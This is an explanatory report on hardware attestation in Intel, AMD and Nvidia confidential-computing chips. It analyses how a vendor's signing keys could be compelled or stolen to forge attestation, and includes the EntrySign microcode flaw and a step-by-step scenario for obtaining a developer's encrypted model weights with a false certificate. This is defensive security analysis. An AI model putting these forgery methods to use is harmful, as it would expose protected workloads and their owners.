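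Anyone with AMD's signing key could do everything the 2021 team did without first disturbing the chip's voltage, including decrypting a virtual machine's memory and extracting the chip's root secret. So even a vendor that kept no record of its chips' secrets during manufacturing could collect them later, one machine at a time.

This is the only one of the four methods that directly exposes running workloads. Researchers have demonstrated it with firmware that the server loads at start-up, so the customer's virtual machine has to start on the server or be moved there after the change. But Shen and Qin explain that AMD servers can also load new SEV firmware and microcode without restarting. A host could therefore probably load vendor-signed spy firmware while a virtual machine was already running, though nobody has shown this.

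The same conclusion about Intel is an inference. The PCK depends on the version number of the Intel enclave that uses it, so an altered enclave with Intel's signature and the same version number should receive the genuine PCK and be able to certify anything. Altered microcode could do at least as much, since it handles the secrets underlying the PCK.

Vendors release firmware only occasionally, so they can keep these signing keys offline, although neither company documents whether it does. One signed file would work on every chip that accepts the key, but someone would have to install the file on each server.

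The trace is a file on the server's flash chip, where the relying party can't see it. An investigator who read the chip would find that the file had a valid AMD signature but matched no public release. AMD's newest report format records which security mitigations are active, but the security processor's firmware assembles the report, so altered firmware could presumably put any values in those fields.

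### One AMD key for certificates and firmware

On the processors that the 2021 team examined, the AMD Root Key both certified chips and authenticated the security processor's firmware.

Anyone who stole such a key could pass off nonexistent chips as real and also take over real ones. AMD would then have to replace the certificates that customers rely on and make chips in other companies' data centres refuse firmware with a valid signature.

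Milan is a partial exception, because its SEV firmware has a separate signing key. A thief with only that key could alter the SEV firmware but couldn't certify chips. A thief with the root key could get around this separation by signing a modified security-processor operating system that accepts a different SEV key.

Signing firmware with the root key also makes the key harder to protect. A root key that certifies one intermediate can stay in a safe for years, but AMD would have needed this one for each new version of the operating system. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a root key that signs only intermediate certificates, which doesn't match what the 2021 team found on Milan. The description may fit Genoa and Turin, which came out after that study, if AMD has since moved to separate keys for certificates and firmware.

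### EntrySign and the value of a microcode signature

Outsiders briefly had a similar power over AMD's microcode. In September 2024, five Google researchers told AMD about a flaw, which they called EntrySign, that let them make its processors accept microcode AMD had never signed. Solar Designer (2025) passed on Google's explanation in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, in two posts to a security mailing list.

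A processor verifies a microcode update by reducing it to a short hash and checking the signature against that hash. It also hashes the public key and compares the result with the expected value. These checks are safe only if nobody can construct a second update, or a second key, with the same hash.

AMD used a function called CMAC for both hashes. CMAC lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes to their messages. It processes a message piece by piece and scrambles the running result with the key at each step. Anyone who knows the key can follow these steps and choose a piece that produces whatever result they want.

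A much simplified version shows the problem. Start from 0. For each number in the message, add it to the running result, multiply by a secret key of 7 and keep the last digit. Suppose that AMD has signed the message 4, 2, 5:

| Step | AMD's message | Running result | Attacker's message | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | (0 + 4) × 7 = 28, so 8 | 9 | (0 + 9) × 7 = 63, so 3 |
| 2 | 2 | (8 + 2) × 7 = 70, so 0 | 1 | (3 + 1) × 7 = 28, so 8 |
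| 3 | 5 | (0 + 5) × 7 = 35, so 5 | 7 | (8 + 7) × 7 = 105, so 5 |

The attacker wanted the message to begin with 9, 1 and picked 7 as the last number to get the same result. AMD's signature on 5 is therefore also valid for the attacker's message. Someone who didn't know the multiplier couldn't have worked out which number to add. A proper hash function has no secret key, and its designers make sure that nobody can get a chosen result by adding extra data.

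Every processor has to contain the key to check updates, so a leak from one chip exposes all the others that share it. In this case, the researchers did not have to spend long breaking into a chip, because they recognised the key on an old Zen 1 processor as an example printed in a public standard from NIST, the US standards agency. AMD kept using the key until at least Zen 4.

The researchers published a harmless demonstration in which their microcode made the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time. It also signaled that the number was invalid, so properly written programs would ignore it. A real attacker would leave out the signal. If the enclave on server 412 relied on that instruction alone to create its key pair, the host could work out the private key and decrypt the model key as it was sent to the enclave, even though the attestation report would be genuine.

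Chen and Ahn had anticipated this kind of attack a decade earlier in *Security Analysis of x86 Processor Microcode* (2014), where they argued that malicious microcode could change the instructions that processors use for virtualization and cryptography. AMD accepted that EntrySign could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of an SEV-SNP guest. An attacker needed administrator access to the host, but SEV-SNP is supposed to protect guests even from someone with that access.

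AMD replaced CMAC with a secure hash function and updated the security processor so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load any microcode. Customers can confirm the fix by checking that the SNP firmware version in their reports is at least 24 on Milan or 23 on Genoa. In April 2025, AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), an operating system update isn't enough, and the server's manufacturer has to provide new start-up firmware.

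EntrySign is good evidence of what someone can do with microcode that the processor accepts, but it provides little evidence of how hard it would be to steal AMD's signing key, which the researchers never had. The fix blocks updates forged by outsiders, but a malicious update signed with AMD's own key would still pass the new check.

### Signing false verification data

Intel, or a thief with its signing keys, could sign a false version table or revocation list to make a relying party accept a machine it would otherwise have refused.

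This alone isn't enough to forge a report, because the forger also needs a machine with a known flaw or an already stolen key. For example, a false version table could list a server's firmware as up to date when it was vulnerable to a published attack. The developer would then release the model key to that server, and its administrator could use the attack to read the key.

A thief with only the key that signs the version tables could make an old machine look current, but couldn't make the TEE.fail researchers' revoked certificate valid again, because Intel signs its revocation lists with other keys.

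The data expires, so Intel has to keep signing fresh copies and probably keeps the table key in or near the online service that distributes them. The key covers all Intel's platforms, but each table describes a processor model, so a forged table can't raise the status of just one chip. It also doesn't affect workloads already running elsewhere.

This method leaves the clearest trace of the four. Intel's tables are public and should be the same for everyone, so if a customer kept a false table with Intel's signature, anyone could compare it with the public version. The forger would therefore want to show the false table only to the victim, which would require controlling the victim's download or a local cache.

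The method is much weaker against AMD customers. They can choose their own minimum versions from AMD's security bulletins, such as the one on EntrySign. AMD could publish a minimum that was too low, but it would be misleading everyone in public. Its revocation list can't ordinarily single out one chip, so the list contains little that a forger would need to hide.

### Calculating a real chip's key from stored secrets

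A vendor that has kept a chip's secrets can sign as that chip without issuing a new certificate. The documents support this better for some products than for others.

The evidence is strongest for Intel's multi-processor servers. Intel states in its registration service documentation that it stores the root keys of directly registered servers and later derives the public half of each PCK from them. It doesn't mention deriving the private half, but computing an elliptic-curve public key requires the private key, so the service must derive that first. Intel can therefore sign as any of these servers.

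Indirect registration offers less protection than it seems to, because the owner has to submit the server's root keys again for each new certificate. A vendor ordered to impersonate the server could keep the keys the next time the owner submits them. Intel could also impersonate a single-processor machine, using its copy of the root provisioning key.

AMD can calculate the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Keys (VLEKs) that cloud providers' machines share, because it holds the seeds. It can very probably also calculate each chip's own signing key, though it hasn't confirmed that it keeps the root secrets.

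Each secret covers one chip or server, except the VLEK seeds, each of which covers one provider's machines of one generation. But a vendor's database contains the secrets of a great many chips. Intel's registration service and AMD's certificate service are both online, and AMD's probably relies on the stored root secrets.

The forger can't use these secrets to read running workloads. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the security processor creates each virtual machine's memory key with a random-number generator inside the chip. The key doesn't depend on anything AMD could have stored.

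This method leaves almost no trace. The certificate is real, and the vendor's service returns the same one to anybody who asks. A list of approved chips doesn't help, because the forger can choose a chip on the list. The developer might still notice server 412 appearing to be in two places at once.

On Intel machines, a changed signing key may also reveal a forgery. If Intel really erased the root sealing key, it can't reproduce the key that signs server 412's reports, so it would have to certify a new one to forge them. A developer who had recorded the old key would see it change without an update to explain it.

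### How the four methods compare

Entries marked with an asterisk are inferences from the design. The others rest on the vendors' documents or on published research.

| Method | Key or secret needed | Online or offline | Chips covered | Running workloads | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | An intermediate or root key | Intermediate online*, root mostly offline* | One AMD generation; all Intel machines of one kind, or all of them with the root | Safe, except through migration | A certificate that conflicts with the real one* |
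| Altered firmware | A firmware, microcode or enclave-signing key | Can be offline* | All chips that accept the signature, once someone installs the file | Exposed on that server | An unpublished signed file on the server* |
| False verification data | Intel's table key, or an authority's key for revocation lists | Online or close to it* | Whole processor models | Safe, unless they start on a flawed server | A signed table that differs from the public one* |
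| Stored chip secrets | A root key, root secret or VLEK seed | Online for Intel's registered servers; online for AMD* | One chip or server, or one provider's generation | Safe | Almost none |

A thief would probably prefer an intermediate key, because it works for any chip and doesn't require further access to the vendor's systems. A vendor that wanted to hide the forgery would probably use a stored secret instead, because that doesn't require a second certificate.

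### One false certificate and the developer's weights

Suppose the developer's 1,000 servers have AMD's Turin processors, and somebody compels AMD to help obtain the model. (Whether a government could lawfully do so is a separate question.) The developer's key server accepts only the 1,000 listed chips, and only with the latest firmware.

1. The attacker generates a signing key on an ordinary computer. AMD certifies it as the key of server 412's chip, running the latest firmware.
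2. The attacker connects to the key server, claims to be server 412 and receives a nonce.
3. The attacker's program creates a second key pair for receiving the model key. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and writes the result into the free field of a report.
4. It fills in the rest of the report with the measurement of the developer's program, server 412's identifier and a policy that forbids debugging. The cloud provider can supply the measurement, because the developer's software image is unencrypted until it starts.
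5. The attacker signs the report and sends it with AMD's certificate.
6. The key server finds a valid chain up to AMD's root, a listed chip, current versions, the right measurement and a fresh nonce. It encrypts the model key to the attacker's public key.

An attacker who also has a copy of the encrypted weights can now decrypt them. The theft required one certificate from AMD and no unusual activity on any of the 1,000 servers.

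The developer might also have used AMD's identity block, which lets a customer sign the expected measurement in advance. A real chip won't start a virtual machine that doesn't match, and its report includes a hash of the customer's key. But the attacker hasn't started a virtual machine on any chip, so they can just copy the hash into a forged report. Requiring a GPU report as well wouldn't stop them, since they could use a genuine one from another machine, as TEE.fail demonstrated.

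The developer's arrangement is realistic. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, describes an Nvidia reference design for AI data centres in which a key broker releases the keys to encrypted models only after attestation succeeds. A broker that relies on the CPU vendor's certificates would make the same mistake as the developer's key server.

The extra request could give the attacker away. Server 412 may already have its key, and the developer could ask why it is requesting another. The attacker can try to avoid this by waiting for a restart and intercepting the real server's connection. If the real enclave doesn't check who is sending it the model key, the attacker can pass the key on, and server 412 will start normally. If the enclave does check, the attacker has to let it make its own request afterwards, and the key server's log will show two requests for one restart.

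### What the vendor still can't do

A signing key doesn't give its owner access to anybody's network. In the example, the attacker had to reach the key server and obtain the encrypted weights. If the key server accepts connections only from the cloud provider's network, the attacker needs the provider's cooperation or a way into its systems, as well as AMD's help. Using altered firmware also requires that cooperation or access, because someone has to install it on server 412.

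A vendor could include the altered firmware in a regular update, but many people would handle it. The EntrySign fix shows how hard it is to keep such a release quiet. In January 2025, about two weeks before Google and AMD announced the flaw, the motherboard maker ASUS mentioned the fix on a public download page. Solar Designer recalls that ASUS removed it within a day or so, but researchers had already noticed and were discussing how to extract the update. A file for a single server would attract much less attention.

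The vendor also can't decrypt previously recorded traffic by forging a report, because report-signing keys can only sign. If server 412 created a new key pair for each connection and deleted it afterwards, the vendor would have no key to decrypt the recordings.

Secrets that an Intel enclave has sealed to its own machine should stay sealed too. Suppose server 412 has Intel processors and saves the model key to disk in sealed form so it can restart without contacting the key server. Someone who steals the disk should be unable to decrypt the key, even with Intel's help, if Intel has erased its copy of the root sealing key, as it claims. On multi-processor servers, Intel may have stored the platform keys, but the company enclaive says in its documentation that sealing also depends on another value unique to the server.

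But the chip can still unseal the data, and altered microcode on server 412 could probably make it do so. Sealing therefore protects the model key from a vendor that has only its own records and signing keys, but not from one that can get its code onto the server.

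## Judging whether a vendor could be compelled or robbed

No government is publicly known to have forced a chip vendor to misuse its attestation keys, and there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the keys Intel, AMD or Nvidia use to certify their chips. The lack of evidence is mildly reassuring about theft, because stolen keys tend to be discovered when someone uses them. It is much less reassuring about secret orders, because the people who know about them usually aren't allowed to discuss them.

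The closest evidence comes from other technology companies. Governments have demanded signatures, keys and product changes from them, and thieves have stolen signing keys from companies whose business depended on those keys. For each legal power, the developer with 1,000 rented servers needs to know whether a government could use it to compel a vendor's signature, whether the vendor would have to keep the order secret, and whether the vendor could challenge it.

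### The order that Apple sign special software

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone that one of them had used, but the phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. iPhones run only software that Apple has signed, so the FBI could not get around this by writing its own software.

On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California ordered Apple to disable a phone's erase function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically and remove the delays between attempts. Her *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* suggested that Apple supply a signed software file containing the phone's unique identifier, so that the file would run only on that phone.

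The nearest public precedent for a forged attestation is a US court's order that Apple sign software for one named iPhone against its will. A false AMD certificate for server 412 would be just as narrow. But the FBI already had the iPhone, and its owner, the attacker's employer, had agreed to the search. The AMD certificate would be used to deceive the developer into sending a secret, and no court has publicly considered an order like that.

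Judge Pym relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other decisions. According to the U.S. government (2016), a court has to weigh how far removed the company is from the investigation, how heavy the burden would be and how necessary its help is. Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write the software. AMD could not claim a similar burden, because its service already issues certificates routinely and would only have to sign one more. It would have to argue that the order would ruin its customers' trust. The government told Apple that telephone companies had made this argument decades earlier and lost.

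The government also raised the possibility of taking Apple's signing key. In a footnote, it said it had not asked for Apple's source code and signing key because it thought Apple would find this "less palatable", but it offered this as an alternative if Apple preferred less work. The security expert Schneier, in *Another FBI Filing on the San Bernardino iPhone Case*, called this a threat. Elsewhere in the filing, the government called the source code and the key "the keys to the kingdom" and said it had not requested them.

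Apple had five business days to object, and it did. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and others supported it in court filings. Intel wrote its own brief, which mainly argued, according to Digital Trends, that Congress, not a court, should decide the matter.

Whether a US court can make a company sign software is still an open question, because the Apple case ended without a ruling on it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone* records that the government asked for a delay on March 21, 2016, because an outside party might be able to unlock the phone. A week later the government reported that it had the data, and on March 29 Judge Pym withdrew her order. Her *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) does not discuss whether the original order was lawful. In a similar case in New York, another magistrate judge had concluded that the All Writs Act did not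 give courts the power to issue such an order, and the government was appealing.

The dispute was public, but the court could presumably have sealed the order to Apple. It kept the search warrant in the same investigation sealed for almost two months.

### The Lavabit key

The government's footnote cited the Lavabit case, in which a US court had already demanded a private key. Lavabit was a small encrypted email service whose users included Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about US surveillance. In 2013, the FBI wanted data about one user's messages, and a judge ordered Lavabit's founder, Ladar Levison, to hand over the key that protected all users' connections.

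Levison first delivered the key as a printout in tiny type. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until the FBI received a usable copy. Levison supplied one and shut the service down in August 2013. The court had forbidden him to explain why, and it kept the records sealed until October.

An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because Levison had not properly raised his legal objections in the lower court. The court didn't decide whether the law allows the government to demand such a key, so the case is not a strong precedent on that question.

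A chip vendor ordered to hand over its key could object that it can't copy the key out of its hardware security module. That would be a good objection, but the court could order the vendor to sign something with the module instead. The vendor would probably prefer this, since a single signature does far less damage than a copy of an intermediate key.

Levison could at least warn his customers by closing the service, but Intel or AMD could hardly stop issuing certificates without disrupting every cloud provider that uses their TEEs.

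### Britain's secret notice to Apple

Section 253 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Office give a company a technical capability notice. Liberty (2026), a British civil rights group, describes these notices as secret orders to change a service so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers.

Apple received such a notice in January 2025 concerning Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud data on users' own devices, where Apple can't access them. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the notice reportedly covered the iCloud data of users worldwide. Apple withdrew the option in Britain the next month. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* suggests that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the option, because Apple can read British users' data without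 it.

In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October, the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, noted that the new order reportedly applied only to British users.

Apple contested the demand before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim after a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On November 19, 2026, the judges confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, rejecting the argument that confirming its existence would harm national security. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*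 that a full hearing will take place in the first half of 2027.

According to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the government originally wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's claim secret. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Vice President, the Attorney General and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the issue in more detail with Congress.

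It is unclear whether this power would cover an attestation key. The law applies to a "relevant operator", which broadly means a provider of communications services. A company that only sold chips would have a good argument that it wasn't one, but Intel and AMD also run online certificate services. A notice would also be an indirect way to get a false certificate. According to the British government, Apple's notice only requires it to maintain an ability to help. AMD can already certify any key, so the government would need a further power to make it forge a certificate.

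### American and Chinese intelligence law

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so US intelligence law matters most for the developer. The best-known power is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which agencies could direct communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target.

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives remain valid until they expire. Collection can continue until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). As of November 20, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew Section 702 before that date.

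In 2024, Congress expanded which companies have to help. The definition now covers any service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store communications. A statement in the Congressional Record (2024) says Congress meant only one type of provider, and that the government intended to approach an "extremely small" number of them. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argues that almost every business in the country fits the wording. A chip vendor with an online certificate service arguably does too, though it could reply that it has no access to the servers where its customers keep their data.

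Section 702 would still be poorly suited to stealing the developer's weights. It is for collecting foreign intelligence, and the government may not use it to target Americans or anyone inside the United States, so an American developer should be outside its scope. A foreign developer might not be. Nobody has publicly tested whether the assistance a company must give could include a false certificate.

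An older part of the same act, Title I, looks like a better fit, and it has not lapsed. The government has to apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The court can then order a phone company, a landlord or any other "specified person" to give technical assistance in a way that keeps the surveillance secret. A chip vendor could be such a person if a court accepted that forging a certificate was technical assistance with surveillance.

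A company can challenge a Section 702 directive, but only before the same secret court, which can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply. The Brennan Center puts the fines at $250,000 a day or more. Yahoo fought a directive under an earlier law and lost in 2008, but the public didn't learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep what they know of it secret. The wording is broad enough to cover a demand that a chip vendor sign something with its attestation keys. Chinese officials have denied that the law forces companies to install backdoors. The law lets people complain about officials who exceed their powers, but it also punishes obstruction and provides no way for a company to have an independent court review a request before complying.

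This matters most to customers of Chinese vendors such as Hygon, whose server processors have their own form of attestation. The law also covers the Chinese subsidiaries of American chip makers, but they could help with a forgery only if their staff had access to the signing systems. Outsiders don't know which offices have that access.

### Pressure without a court order

Governments can also pressure a chip vendor without using any of these laws, because they decide where it may sell its products and whether it receives subsidies.

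On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The US had lifted its ban on selling the H20 to China only weeks earlier. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* describes the regulator's concern that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025) reports that the regulator was worried about a US proposal to require tracking and positioning functions in exported chips.

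Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Sun (2025) reports.

This exchange is weak evidence either way. A proposal in Washington doesn't show that the H20 had a backdoor, and Nvidia would have denied one in any case. The denial doesn't cover attestation, because a vendor can certify a fake chip without changing a real one. But the episode shows that Nvidia was under pressure from two governments, one considering a requirement to build something into its chips and the other threatening its sales because of it.

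Intel's relationship with the US government is closer. In August 2025, the government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares, a stake of about 10%, for $8.9 billion. It funded the purchase with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. Some of that money came from Secure Enclave, a programme that pays for making chips for the US government and is unrelated to SGX enclaves.

Under the agreement, the government got no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters. The stake therefore gives the government no legal way to order a signature, but it could still influence Intel informally. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan met Trump, kept his job and agreed to the sale. A company in that position might find it harder to refuse a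 quiet request, though there is no sign that anyone has made one about attestation.

### What thieves have taken from other companies

RSA, a security company, sold SecurID tokens, small devices that displayed a new login code every minute. Each token calculated its codes from a secret seed, and RSA kept copies of the seeds, much as Intel and very probably AMD keep secrets for their chips. In March 2011, intruders got into RSA's network after an employee opened a spreadsheet attached to an email. RSA's security staff noticed the intrusion while it was under way, but too late to stop the theft. The attackers later used information from the theft against the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and RSA offered to replace its customers' tokens.

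The closest case to a forged chip certificate is that of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates. In July 2011, an intruder issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware security modules, and there is no evidence that the intruder copied them. The intruder took over the servers that sent instructions to the modules. According to Fox-IT, which investigated, some of the keys were active so that DigiNotar's software could sign routine files automatically.

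DigiNotar discovered the break-in on July 19, revoked the false certificates it could find and told nobody. It missed the one for Google, which somebody in Iran then used to intercept Gmail connections from about 300,000 internet addresses. The interception came to light only because Google's Chrome browser had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's websites and warned a user in Iran that DigiNotar was not among them. The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, so investigators never established a complete list of false certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting the company altogether, and it went bankrupt in September.

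In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China used a stolen Microsoft key to sign login tokens, which let it read the email of the US Secretary of Commerce, the US ambassador to China and others. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys after a manual replacement caused an outage. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant it also worked for organisations' accounts.

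Microsoft first suspected the thieves had found the key in a record of a software crash, but later admitted it had found no such record containing the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft did not know how or when the thieves had obtained it. Microsoft has since moved the signing service for consumer accounts into confidential virtual machines, so it now relies partly on a chip vendor to protect its keys.

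In spring 2023, a ransomware group published files stolen from the computer maker MSI. Binarly, a firmware security company, found private keys among them for Intel Boot Guard, a feature that makes a computer refuse start-up firmware without the right signature. The keys affected 116 MSI products. Intel pointed out that the computer's manufacturer generates Boot Guard keys, so these were not Intel's own, and they don't sign attestation reports. But each affected machine has a fingerprint of the key in its fuses, and MSI can't replace that fingerprint with an update.

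In early 2022, a group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia, one of the TEE vendors, and published two of the company's certificates for signing Windows software, along with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted them for some drivers, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. The stolen keys were unrelated to GPU attestation.

| Theft | How the company held the keys | How long misuse went unseen | Who found it |
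|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (2011) | Copies of the seeds on systems that intruders could reach | About two months passed between the theft and the attack on Lockheed Martin | RSA noticed the theft, Lockheed Martin the attack |
| DigiNotar (2011) | In hardware security modules, some ready to sign automatically | About seven weeks for the Google certificate | A Gmail user in Iran |
| Microsoft (2023) | In use for seven years; nobody knows how it got out | At least a month | The US State Department |
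| MSI (2023) | Among files on the company's network | No confirmed misuse | The thieves published the keys and Binarly identified them |
| Nvidia (2022) | Among files on the company's network | Days after publication | Researchers who examined malware |

The DigiNotar and Microsoft cases should worry a chip vendor's customers most, because in both the company that owned the key failed to notice the misuse, and an outsider found it by luck or unusual care. In Microsoft's case the outsider was the State Department, which had written its own alert for suspicious access to mailboxes, using detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for. The developer's nearest equivalent to those logs is the key server's log.

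### How likely is a forged signature?

People who think a vendor's keys are unlikely to be abused make two main arguments. A chip vendor sells TEEs on the promise that nobody can forge a report, so forging one would risk that business for no gain. It can also keep its most important keys offline, where a thief would have to get into a guarded room and would probably need help from several employees.

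The commercial argument is a good reason to expect a vendor to refuse an informal request and to fight an order in court, as Apple did in both countries. But it would matter less once the vendor had lost and faced a daily fine. The penalty for being caught may also be smaller than it seems. DigiNotar went bankrupt because browsers could drop it without much trouble. RSA and Microsoft survived. A cloud provider can't replace thousands of Intel processors as easily as a browser maker can delete a certificate.

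Offline storage works against thieves, but a court can order the people with access to open the safe. The intermediate keys behind Intel's and AMD's online certificate services aren't kept offline, and the DigiNotar intruder exploited roughly the same arrangement.

People who worry more about vendors point out that a secret order for one certificate would leave hardly any evidence. The British notice to Apple reached the newspapers within weeks, but it affected a product with millions of users, and Apple had to withdraw a feature publicly. If AMD certified one false key for a single server, only a handful of employees might know.

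The lack of known cases is good evidence against a government having forced a TEE vendor to forge reports on a large scale, but almost no evidence against a rare, careful forgery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that forced mass forgery has happened. If the public would have had a 90% chance of finding out, hearing of no cases should lower the 20% to about 2%. If they start with the same 20% for a single targeted forgery, which the public would have had only a 10% chance of discovering, it should fall only to about 18%. The lack of known cases isn't evidence that secret orders exist, either.

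A better reason to expect few such orders is that governments usually have easier options. The FBI dropped its case against Apple once someone else could open the phone. A government with authority over the developer can demand the weights directly, and one with authority over the cloud provider can have a technician attach a cheap memory probe to the server. Forcing the vendor makes most sense when the developer is foreign, accepts only listed chips, and uses a data centre where the government can't touch the hardware.

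A developer whose likely opponents are competitors or criminals faces little risk from a compelled signature. Theft of the vendor's keys is the more realistic threat. A developer whose model a government might want should assume that the vendor's own government could get a signature if it tried hard enough. Requiring a report from Nvidia and another from Intel or AMD would not change this, because the same government has authority over all three companies.

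## Carrying out a TCB recovery

Vendors can repair many flaws with an update, including the ones behind Foreshadow and SGAxe. But an attacker can keep running the old version, or keep using keys stolen from it, so the update alone doesn't make reports trustworthy again. That requires a TCB recovery. The vendor ships a fixed component with a higher security version number and issues credentials for it, the server operator installs the component, and the relying party stops accepting machines that don't have it. This last step can come more than a year after the vendor has done its part.

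### From Intel's fix to a new certificate

Intel numbers its recoveries, and each one covers a batch of flaws. Recovery 21, from February 2026, concerns only TDX. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, it deals with reads and writes outside the memory meant for the TDX module, Intel's trusted firmware for protected virtual machines.

A recovery goes through these steps:

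1. Intel fixes the flaw, raises the component's security version number and signs the new version.
2. The operator installs it on each server.
3. Intel issues Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) certificates for the new version and publishes version tables that rate the old one as out of date.
4. The operator downloads each server's new certificate.
5. The relying party downloads the new tables and compares incoming reports with them.

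How much work the operator has depends on which component had the flaw.

| Component | How the fix reaches the server | What has to happen before reports show it |
|---|---|---|
| TDX module | The hypervisor loads a new module | Nothing more if the hypervisor can keep virtual machines running during the change; otherwise a restart |
| Microcode that the operating system can load | An operating system update | For SGX, the operator closes every enclave, runs a special instruction and starts the enclaves again, or restarts the server |
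| Microcode that must come from flash memory | New start-up firmware (BIOS) from the server's manufacturer | A restart |
| Intel's signed start-up code | New BIOS from the manufacturer | A cold reset, which means switching the power off and on |

Suppose the developer's 1,000 servers have 5th-generation Xeon processors. Recovery 20, from August 2025, required new microcode loaded from flash memory, so the cloud provider had to wait for the manufacturer's BIOS update and restart every machine. Recovery 21 requires only version 1.5.24 of the TDX module, which the provider may be able to load without interrupting any virtual machine.

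After a live update, some running virtual machines will have started under the flawed module. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* explains that a TDX report has one field for the module version at launch and another for the version now running. If server 412's virtual machine started in January and the provider updated the module in February, the two fields will differ. The new module can't undo anything an attacker did through the old one, so the developer should check both fields and require a fresh start before sending the virtual machine a new secret.

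### Why the old version can't sign as the new one

Someone who has taken over a server's old firmware can make it report any version number. AMD and Intel therefore tie the signing key to the version. With AMD's chain of hashes, firmware can calculate the keys of older versions but not newer ones. Intel's PCK depends on the version numbers, and an enclave can get keys from the processor only for the current version or older ones.

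Programming the microcode to refuse to derive newer keys when it is out of date would not be enough, because an attacker who had broken the microcode might be able to skip the check. The old microcode must never have access to the material from which the newer keys are derived. Shen and Qin point out that AMD has published its chain of hashes but not how its chips protect the root secret at the top of the chain. Intel's customers also have to take this protection on trust.

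The processor also refuses to load microcode with a lower version number than the microcode it is already running, as Scott_R_Intel, a moderator on Intel's support forum, notes in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*. This stops a host from quietly returning to flawed microcode while the server is running.

Suppose an attacker has stolen server 412's PCK for version 7 through a flaw that version 8 fixes. Once the provider installs version 8, the server signs with a new key that the attacker doesn't have. But the old key still matches a valid Intel certificate for version 7, and any relying party that accepts version 7 will accept the attacker's reports. Even after the provider updates all 1,000 servers, the developer isn't protected until the key server refuses version 7.

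The new version can still produce old sealing keys so that enclaves can open files they saved before the update. An attacker who copied an old sealing key can open those files too. The developer should therefore have each enclave replace any secret it stored, not just re-encrypt it.

### One report, two ratings

Intel's tables list combinations of version numbers from newest to oldest. The relying party's software goes down the list and stops at the first row whose minimums the server meets in full. Here is a simplified table with only two components:

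| Microcode at least | TDX module at least | Rating before the recovery | Rating after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | Not yet listed | UpToDate |
| 5 | 3 | UpToDate | OutOfDate |
| 4 | 2 | OutOfDate | OutOfDate |

A server with microcode 6 and module 3 fails the first row because of its module, although its microcode is newer than required. It meets the second row. Given the same report, a key server that has downloaded the old table rates the server "UpToDate", and one that has downloaded the new table rates it "OutOfDate".

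### A year between "early" and "standard"

A relying party that requests the "early" setting from Intel's certificate service gets each new table on the day Intel publishes the recovery. With the "standard" setting, which is the default, it gets the same table 12 months later.

| From | "Early" gives | "Standard" gives |
|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2026 | Recovery 21 | A table older than recovery 19 |
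| May 13, 2026 | Recovery 21 | Recovery 19 |
| August 12, 2026 | Recovery 21 or a later one | Recovery 20 |
| February 10, 2027 | Recovery 21 or a later one | Recovery 21 |

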